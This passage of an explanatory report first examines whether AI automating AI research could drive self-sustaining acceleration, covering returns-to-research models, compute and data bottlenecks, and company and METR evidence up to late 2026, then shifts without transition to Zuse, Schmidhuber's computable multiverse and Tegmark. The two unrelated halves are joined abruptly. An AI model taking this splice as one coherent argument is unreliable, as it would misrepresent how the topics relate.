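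A shrinking doubling time is therefore not enough to produce an asymptote. In the example with squares, *A* doubles on the first trip, triples on the second and grows sevenfold on the third, so its doubling time falls towards zero even though the generation time never changes.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might take only seconds to improve its scaffold (the software that a developer builds around a model), but improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower loops also progress. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, although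 developers can keep improving a model after its main training.

A minimum generation time would change the first numerical example. Suppose each trip doubles *A* and no trip can take less than three months. The doubling time falls from a year to three months over the first ten doublings, which take a little under six years. After that it stays at three months, and *A* grows sixteenfold every year. The acceleration has ended, but *A* doubles four times as often as at the start. Ord finds it plausible that AI would follow a sequence of this kind and then level off as it approaches some limit. If the percentage gain per trip kept rising, growth would still accelerate after the generation time reached its minimum, though without an asymptote.

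Ord argues that measurements from one stretch of a curve cannot confirm or rule out an asymptote without strong assumptions about the rest, because whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole course. He would still count accelerating returns over that stretch as some evidence for an explosion. Chan and colleagues add that physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

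### Several paths and one bottleneck

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that uses elasticities and does not require constant exponents. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed.

In their basic model of AI, better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms along two paths. The direct path is that what researchers already know makes the next discovery easier or harder. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, which speeds up research. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it. If human labour, computing power and other outside inputs are fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates when the two strengths add up to more than 1.

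Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case. A 1% rise in *A* directly raises the rate of progress by (1 − β)%. It also supplies 1% more labour, which raises the rate by another λ%. The total elasticity is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

Suppose the direct path has a strength of 0.6, and the path through capability has two steps: a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1.2%. The path through capability then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6, which brings the total to 1.2, so progress accelerates. If researchers run short of computing power for experiments, a 1% gain in capability might speed up research by only 0.6%. The strength of that path then falls to 0.3 and the total to 0.9. AI still contributes to its own improvement, but the growth rate falls as the algorithms get better. If more capable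 AI didn't speed up research at all, the path would contribute nothing, however much the algorithms improved capability.

Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs that could cause such a shortage, including human judgment, data and the computing power for running AI researchers. A bottleneck can also arise inside the algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving the computing power that process uses lowers the total from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, but never below 50. A 1% gain in the improvable process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5% at the start but by only about 0.11% after three halvings, and that number is one of the factors along the path.

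Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for AI progress that speeds up at first and then stalls. They think spurts are likely, because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

Algorithmic progress could also keep accelerating without similar gains in AI's other abilities, as in Chalmers's example of programming ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and suggest that a lack of suitable data might hold back the broad ones.

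### Tasks that only people can do

In the models discussed so far, AI either does all the research or contributes to it as a single input. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. He distinguishes AI's efficiency, which is its output per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, from its capability, which is the share of tasks it can do. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

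To see why efficiency isn't sufficient, imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers that needs its tasks done in fixed proportions. AI takes over nine tenths of the work and does it using almost no resources. All 100 researchers can now work on the remaining tenth, which used to occupy ten of them, so the laboratory works at most ten times as fast. To raise that limit, AI has to take over more tasks. If more output on one task can partly make up for less on another, the limit is higher but still finite.

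Greater capability isn't sufficient for continued acceleration either. Without efficiency gains, if the laboratory's computers supply the labour of 1,000 researchers and it employs 100 human researchers, its total research labour can't exceed that of 1,100 people, however many tasks AI learns to do. The laboratory only spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

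The conditions can be stated with two more numbers. Let a 1% rise in the level of AI technology increase efficiency by η% and reduce the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Let σ, between 0 and 1, measure how easily one task can substitute for another. Progress keeps accelerating if

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

If η is 1, the efficiency condition is again that λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and σ at 0.5, the capability condition requires each doubling of AI technology to remove more than about a fifth of the tasks that still need people. Acceleration can last in this model even though AI never takes over all the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. However,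 Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could still stop the process.

Computing power might also grow. Davidson and colleagues include an economic loop in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. This loop could sustain acceleration in the example where λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6. If each doubling of *A* also raised computing power by more than about 41%, the AI workforce would grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty. This acceleration would depend on increasing computing power, so it would not sustain itself with fixed inputs. It would also usually be slower, since somebody has to build the chips and data centres.

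### What remains of "unquestionably"

The mathematics is consistent with Good's earlier steps, but those steps do not guarantee lasting acceleration. In the example with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, AI does all the research and improves without limit, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues likewise criticize Good's "unquestionably", naming diminishing returns and bottlenecks as the two ways an explosion could fail to follow.

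An explosion could still happen in the same example, if the term means years of progress compressed into months. Suppose AI progress had been doubling *A* every year when automation suddenly gave a company a thousand times as much research labour. A jump of this size is conceivable, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. With λ at 0.4, the pace would rise about sixteenfold and then start to fall. The next ten doublings, a decade of progress at the old pace, would still take only about sixteen months.

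Chan and colleagues say that self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. In this model, that is true only if the initial jump counts as self-sustaining acceleration, because growth slows afterwards. The calculation also assumes that a thousandfold increase in labour is as useful as Jones's equation implies, with no shortage of experiments and no problems that researchers have to solve in sequence. If the jump raised the pace only threefold, there would be no explosion in this case, even with AI doing all the research.

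## Does the evidence up to late 2026 show that those conditions hold?

The evidence does not yet show that those conditions hold. Published estimates of the returns to research effort, the ratio λ/β that has to exceed 1, fall both above and below 1. No company yet has AI doing all of its research, so researchers can't measure the ratio under full automation and instead infer it from years in which people did the work. Measurements from late 2026 suggest that AI has begun to speed up AI progress, but a speed-up can occur without being self-sustaining.

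### Returns estimated from past research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns to research in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. For each field, it compares the growth in software efficiency with the growth in published papers, a proxy for the number of researchers.

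The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the language model interval lies entirely above 1.

A count of language papers omits research in other fields that contributed ideas. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. If the omitted fields grew more slowly than the counted one, total research effort doubled fewer times than the estimate assumes, and the true returns are higher than estimated. Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction, which arises because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some software improvements, including the Transformer, bring large gains only at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, the returns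 would probably be lower than the historical record suggests.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated the returns using OpenAI's staff and computing power after 2022. Language-model algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing power took roughly two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. The combined research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts the returns just below 1.

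A further problem for all these estimates is that in a software-driven explosion, AI labour grows but the stock of chips does not. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard formula in which research input is proportional to compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). Doubling labour alone then raises research input by only 26%, and the relevant returns are a third of the original estimate.

| Field | Measure of research input | Estimated returns | Returns with computing power fixed |
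|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.32 |

With this correction, none of the estimates supports self-sustaining acceleration. However, the formula reflects one assumption about how well labour can replace computing power, and the evidence on this is poor.

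Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate without the correction. They averaged the results for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, because training efficiency has recently doubled about that often. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

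The calculation's λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since Jones's model allows at most 1. It means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress. The count of papers may have missed some of the labour. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping its ratio to β the same reduces β to 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from today's pace, and a sudden jump in research labour at full automation, which it leaves out, could shorten the time considerably.

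Tadepalli tested his two conditions separately. For efficiency, he compared how fast the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of performance fell with how fast staff at leading laboratories grew. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and staff grew about 2.4-fold, so he estimated returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

He measured capability by METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He assumed that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's tests, so that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting estimate of returns was 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

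Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI is becoming more efficient. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws where efficiency improved most slowly, but they did in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

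### How AI can fall short now and still pass after full automation

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps research enough to sustain acceleration. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition for sustained acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. The second is how much research effort rises for each additional ECI point, which they did not know. The third is how much the index rises as algorithms improve. Each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a tripling adds about seven. Given the first and third values, acceleration sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

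For comparison, they roughly estimated the productivity gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

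Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is self-reported. They add that the gain on individual tasks is usually larger than the gain to research as a whole, which also needs experiments. The true figure may therefore be well below 9%.

But the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements made after the main training run are included. If research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. Recent gains could also be higher than that average. If the first eight points had added 4% each and the last eight 14% each, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the latest models would be close to the 15% threshold.

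Spending offers another way to estimate the unknown number. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of an extra ECI point depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Older estimates of how far capability can replace quantity imply that an extra point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. To reach the threshold, a company would then have to spend at least half, and possibly all, of its research budget on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues believe the current share is low, but it is changing quickly. They report OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

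This result is consistent with the calculation by Chan and colleagues, because the two describe different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research, so a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to research labour. When AI does only part of the work, a gain of 9% per ECI point implies that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by about 0.56%. Multiplying this by returns of 1 gives about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Using the average returns of about 1.39 in their calculation raises the product only to 0.78.

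Automating the rest of the research could therefore make the process speed up instead of slowing down, but not on the estimates in the table that are below 1.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the hypothesis had not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. He gave several reasons for doubt, including that good ideas become harder to find, intelligence rises more slowly than the resources put into it, physical limits restrict growth, and one slow part of a process can hold back the whole.

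The measurements support the first point. With β at 1.01, the average value that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of software quality would halve each time quality doubled if the number of researchers stayed fixed. But this does not show whether AI labour would grow fast enough to compensate. The estimates of returns bear directly on that question, but they conflict.

On the second point, Cunningham and colleagues report that the ECI has risen by a roughly constant amount, about 4.5 points judging from their figure, each time the computing power for training doubles. Equal gains in the score therefore require ever larger additions of computing power, as Thorstad expected of intelligence. Progress could still accelerate if each point made research sufficiently more productive. The 15% threshold for returns of 1 already accounts for the index's slow response.

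Physical limits are harder to test, because nobody has measured how far AI is from them. Thorstad was arguing against the claim that machines would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and physical limits matter more for that claim than for an explosion in this report's sense. AI might make a decade of progress in a year and still be far from any physical limit. Bottlenecks are a more immediate objection, and researchers have studied several possible ones.

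### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and AI labour cannot simply replace those tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour and computing power can substitute for each other. When salaries rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should use more computing power per researcher. They looked for this pattern in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

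In the basic model, a 1% rise in the relative price of labour went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per researcher. Any rise above 1% means that labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

Their other model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and it gives an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

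The results differ because the largest AI models have grown so much. Suppose a laboratory's computing power for research grows tenfold while its largest training run grows a hundredfold. The laboratory can then run only a tenth as many experiments at full scale. Better algorithms do not solve this problem in the model, since they make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

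The data are too weak to decide between these models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always one third of training computing power at every company. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could, and they acknowledge that this could badly distort their result for large experiments.

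Other evidence is also divided. Henry Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a University of Chicago team found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to discover and test. If so, a company with millions of AI researchers could still lack the computing power to run enough experiments. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI might improve those predictions.

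A shortage of computing power might also allow a large speed-up before it stopped further acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considered a formula in which labour and computing power are imperfect complements. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by no more than about 30 times. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about 12 days. If that pace lasted for several months, it would be an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, despite the ceiling on acceleration. The ceiling would be far lower if labour and large experiments are almost perfect complements, as Whitfill and Wu's second model suggests.

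### Data, difficult tasks and long training runs

AI models also need data, and Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from those that a computer confirms as correct. This method suits AI research because a program can measure whether a change makes training faster, whereas in biology a model may have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

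Better data may also explain much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that it explains most of it. Some of these gains can mostly be made only once, but others could continue if AI learned to design better training exercises for its successors. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, and they say an explosion could be less likely if data plays a large role.

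The evidence on tasks that resist automation is indirect. Tadepalli's capability condition held in 85% of his draws, which suggests that AI is taking over tasks fast enough. But he measures a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a person, so in his calculation AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, shows that the kind of task matters too. Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer, succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If some short tasks remain difficult for AI, longer time horizons will overstate the share of research that it can do. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks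 will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

No direct evidence shows how far long training runs would limit an explosion, but the calculation of a tenfold speed-up shows why they matter. The third doubling of software quality has to happen in about 2.6 months, less time than some training runs now take, and the ninth in about two weeks. Developers can keep this pace only if they shorten training drastically or find most of their improvements without a new training run. Better training efficiency would help, because a company could reach the same capability sooner with the same chips. Chan and colleagues do not know how far such methods can go.

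### What the companies report

Companies have better access to the relevant data than outside researchers, but they choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work.

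As Tadepalli explains, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The company used its own models for the ratings and has published neither the list of categories nor the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check whether the remaining 74% includes the tasks on which progress depends most.

The share of code is an even less direct measure of research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Eight times as much code need not bring eight times as many useful discoveries, especially if researchers still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project, which is part of the judgment that people still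 contribute. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. In the same month, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) was sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would mean newer models were not much better at the work that matters most for an explosion.

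According to OpenAI's November update, the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these tasks are comparable to the ones Naam considered, the trend is no longer flat. But OpenAI estimated the success rates itself, and its agents still failed on most tasks in both groups.

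The update also includes a survey of what researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Under the formula that gives computing power a weight of two thirds, losing that much computing power would reduce research input by about 21%, and losing that many staff would reduce it by about 16%. On that basis, the agents raise research input by roughly 20% to 25%, far less than the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The comparison is rough because the formula may be wrong and researchers who gave up the best agents might still have older ones.

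### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. METR published a more independent assessment of the company in November. According to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* (2026), by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, METR spent 11 weeks examining confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

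Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a wide interval for the speed-up, about 1.3 to 3, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted part of the report, so readers cannot check all of the evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share uncertain.

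METR's central estimate is compatible with the system card. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is a large effect but less than a doubling. The interval includes both a much smaller effect and one well above a doubling.

A speed-up of this size may require a much larger increase in research labour. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data, so doubling overall progress requires more than doubling the speed of research work. Under the formula that gives labour a weight of one third, raising research input 1.7-fold with the same computing power takes nearly five times as much labour. Yet Cunningham and colleagues thought that even a fourfold productivity gain was probably an overestimate. Labour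 may therefore replace computing power more easily than the formula implies, AI may have contributed less than METR estimated, or the productivity gain may have been larger than Cunningham and colleagues believed.

Mowshowitz argues that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings would put full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI doing all the research, less than a year away. METR found no conclusive evidence of major obstacles in the coming year, but it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training without people. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Technical primer* (2026), at the end of November, that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that the future pace of automation is uncertain.

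The speed-up at Anthropic also happened while the company could still add staff and computing power, so it does not show what would happen if those inputs stayed fixed. Comparing two periods shows only one change in pace, which could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single step to a faster but steady rate.

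## Why would anyone think that every computable universe exists?

Nobody can observe other universes, so the case for the computable multiverse rests on arguments rather than measurements like those of AI progress. One main argument is that a program that generates every computable universe can be much shorter than a program that generates only one of them. The other is that it seems arbitrary for one possible universe to exist and not the others. Both go beyond the older idea that our own universe works like a computer.

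### Zuse's calculating space

That older idea comes from the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who asked in *Calculating Space* (1969) whether nature is digital, analog or a mixture of the two. Classical physics treats quantities such as field strength as continuous, while quantum physics allows only separate values for some of them. He explored what would follow if every physical quantity had only separate values.

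His model was a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that can each be in a limited number of states. At every tick, each cell's new state depends on its own old state and those of its neighbours. A particle would be a pattern that travels across the grid.

In one of Zuse's examples, each cell in a row has a pressure and each boundary between cells has a velocity, all in whole numbers. At every tick, each velocity falls by the pressure ahead of it minus the pressure behind it. Each pressure then falls by the velocity ahead of it minus the velocity behind it. If one cell starts with a pressure of 1, the boundary just behind it starts with a velocity of 1, and everything else starts at 0, the pair of 1s moves forward one cell per tick. The pair is a pulse that travels without changing shape, although the rules cover only individual pressures and velocities.

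Zuse took such models seriously mainly because the exact laws of classical physics require infinite information in every region of space, however small. He doubted that we are justified in assuming a model of nature that no calculation can simulate. But he called his ideas immature and saw a conflict with relativity, because a grid gives one frame of reference a special status.

Zuse also estimated the size of such a universe. If it is 10<sup>41</sup> elementary lengths across and each elementary cube holds one bit, it contains 10<sup>123</sup> bits and has 2 to the power of 10<sup>123</sup> possible states. It passes through only one sequence of these states. A multiverse also needs the other sequences, and in 1997 Schmidhuber offered a reason for adding them.

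### Why all the strings can cost less than one

Schmidhuber argued that computing all universes can take less information than computing just one. The same is true of printing strings of 1,000 bits. A program can print all of them by counting in binary from a thousand 0s to a thousand 1s, which takes 44 characters, or 352 bits, in Python. Printing just one usually takes a far longer program, because the shortest program for a typical string is barely shorter than a command to print it followed by the string itself.

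The program that prints all the strings is short because it doesn't have to specify any particular one. Picking out one string from the printout would still take about 1,000 bits, and critics of the multiverse have based an objection on this. Although the program is short, no computer in our universe could finish running it, because it prints about 10<sup>301</sup> strings.

To apply this to universes, Schmidhuber assumed that a universe moves forward in separate steps and that its state at each step can be described in a finite number of bits. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, such as when an atom decays, so a complete record of our history must also include how each of them turned out. Suppose the laws and the starting state take 1,000 bits, and a million random events follow, each with two equally likely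 outcomes. Recording one such history takes about 1,001,000 bits, but a program that works through every combination of outcomes needs little more than 1,000.

The result resembles the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. In Schmidhuber's version, however, some programs have the same output up to a certain moment and different outputs after it, without anything splitting.

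### One program that runs all the others

A single program can't run all programs one after another, because some programs never stop, and the first of these would keep the rest waiting for ever. It can't leave those programs out either, since no general method can identify them. The schedule in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper avoids the problem by giving the programs turns:

1. List all programs in order of length, starting with the empty program, and in a fixed alphabetical order within each length.
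2. Give program 1 every second step, so that it runs at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.
3. Give program 2 every second step of those that are left, which are steps 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on.
4. Give program 3 every second step of those still left, which are steps 4, 12, 20 and so on, and continue in the same way down the list.

The first sixteen steps therefore go to programs 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 5. A program that has finished leaves its turns unused. Program 20 gets about one step in a million and reaches its thousandth instruction at roughly step one billion. But every program keeps getting turns, so each moment in the history of each computable universe is computed after a finite number of steps. The inhabitants would not notice the waits, because their clocks and thoughts also stop between turns.

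In his 2000 paper, Schmidhuber compared this schedule with a program that lists all strings in order of length. The list reaches a string of a thousand 1s only after about 2<sup>1000</sup> other strings. The schedule reaches it much sooner, because a very short program prints 1s forever and the schedule slows that program by only a fixed factor. The list also produces only longer and longer beginnings of an infinite history, never the whole history.

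The fixed factor can still be enormous. The 1997 paper writes programs with three symbols (0, 1 and the comma), so a ten-symbol program comes no earlier than number 29,525 on the list and gets at most one step in every 2<sup>29,525</sup>. Schmidhuber's 2000 paper therefore introduced a faster schedule, called FAST, which works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program of up to *i* bits from the beginning, giving a program of *l* bits 2<sup>*i*−*l*</sup> instructions. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 instructions and a ten-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before.

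### Why simple universes get most of the weight

In the 2000 paper, Schmidhuber assumed that our universe's history comes from a formally describable probability distribution, meaning one that a finite program can produce. The program may run forever and revise its output, as long as it revises each digit only finitely many times.

This is more permissive than ordinary computability. For example, suppose a digit is 1 if a certain program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A second program can write 0, run the first program, and change the 0 to a 1 if the first program stops. The digit changes at most once and ends up correct, but nobody watching can be sure that a 0 is final.

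The condition is permissive but still excludes most distributions, because there are more distributions than finite programs. Schmidhuber acknowledged that this makes his assumption a strong bias, though he added that there is no physical evidence against it.

It follows that universes without short descriptions get little weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that a 200-bit program can calculate the weights. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,024 universes can have a weight of 1/1,024 or above. Anyone who has the program can list these universes and give each a ten-bit number. The program and the number together describe the universe in about 210 bits. A universe with no description shorter than 1,000 bits therefore can't be on the list, and by the same reasoning its weight must be something like 2<sup>−800</sup> or less.

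Schmidhuber's theorems extend this to more general distributions, with small corrections. But the result is informative only if the distribution itself has a fairly short description, because a distribution that takes 5,000 bits to describe could give most of its weight to a single universe that also takes 5,000 bits to describe.

None of this requires more than one universe, since a single history could be drawn at random from the distribution. Schmidhuber preferred the whole ensemble because a random draw needs true randomness, and a truly random string has no compact explanation. If one program runs all the others, there is no need to pick one at random.

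### The universal prior and the speed prior

The universal prior of a string *x* is the probability that a universal computer prints *x* and stops when coin tosses supply the bits of its program:

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x} 2^{-l(p)}$$

Here *l*(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. The 1997 paper uses three symbols, so there each extra symbol divides a program's contribution by three instead of two. The computer must be able to determine from the program itself where the program ends, so no complete program is the beginning of another. This keeps the total over all strings from exceeding 1.

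If exactly three programs print *x*, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, the prior of *x* is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16. In general, the sum is within a constant factor of the shortest program's term, and switching to another universal computer also changes the prior by at most a constant factor. Because our universe's history has been regular so far, Schmidhuber concluded that a short program probably generates it.

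No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print *x*. It also ignores running time. Schmidhuber proposed instead that the total probability of everything that FAST cannot compute within time *t* should be inversely proportional to *t*. Each phase of FAST takes twice as long as the last, so it gets half the weight, which leads to the speed prior:

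$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p\ \text{gives}\ x\ \text{in phase}\ i} 2^{-l(p)}$$

The inner sum covers the programs whose output in phase *i* begins with *x*.

The two priors can disagree about which of two histories is more probable. Suppose one history comes from a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps, and another from a 12-bit program that needs only 16. Under the universal prior, the 10-bit program contributes four times as much as the 12-bit program. Under the speed prior, each doubling of the running time halves a program's contribution. FAST first completes the 10-bit program in phase 20 and the 12-bit program in phase 16. Summed over all phases, their contributions are 2<sup>−29</sup> and 2<sup>−27</sup>, so the 12-bit program contributes four times as much.

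*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presents this prior as a measure of simplicity that gives computable and nearly optimal predictions. As a claim about universes, the prior needs a different defence, and Schmidhuber argued that a "Great Programmer" with limited resources would choose the fastest way of computing everything. Someone who doubts that such a programmer exists, or that resources limit what exists, has no comparable reason to prefer the speed prior.

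### Tegmark's route through mathematics

Tegmark reached his multiverse without starting from programs. His argument in *The Mathematical Universe* runs as follows:

1. There is an external physical reality that is completely independent of humans.
2. A complete description of it must therefore make sense to beings who share none of our concepts, such as aliens or future supercomputers. It cannot rely on words like "particle", whose meaning depends on human experience.
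3. Without such words, the description consists only of abstract entities and the relations between them, which is what Tegmark means by a mathematical structure.
4. If external reality matches a mathematical structure in every respect, it is that structure.

One small structure has two entities, 0 and 1, and a form of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. We can relabel 0 as "even" and 1 as "odd", since two odd numbers add up to an even one. The relations stay the same, so Tegmark counts both versions as one structure.

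Step 4 is easy to doubt. A mathematical structure might capture every relation between things in the world even if the things themselves are not mathematical. Tegmark replied that any properties beyond those relations would have no observable effects. We couldn't test for such properties, but that doesn't show that they are absent.

The four steps concern only our own universe. To argue that others exist, Tegmark took up the physicist John Wheeler's question of why our universe obeys these particular equations and not others. If our universe is one mathematical structure among many, something would have to make it real while the rest remained merely mathematical. Tegmark found this division unacceptable and proposed that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing. Any structure complex enough to contain self-aware beings would then seem physically real to them.

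Tegmark held that anyone who accepts the mathematical universe has to accept the multiverse too. This inference depends on his proposal that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same. Without that proposal, our universe could be a mathematical structure even if some mathematical structures were not universes, just as dogs are animals even though some animals are not dogs.

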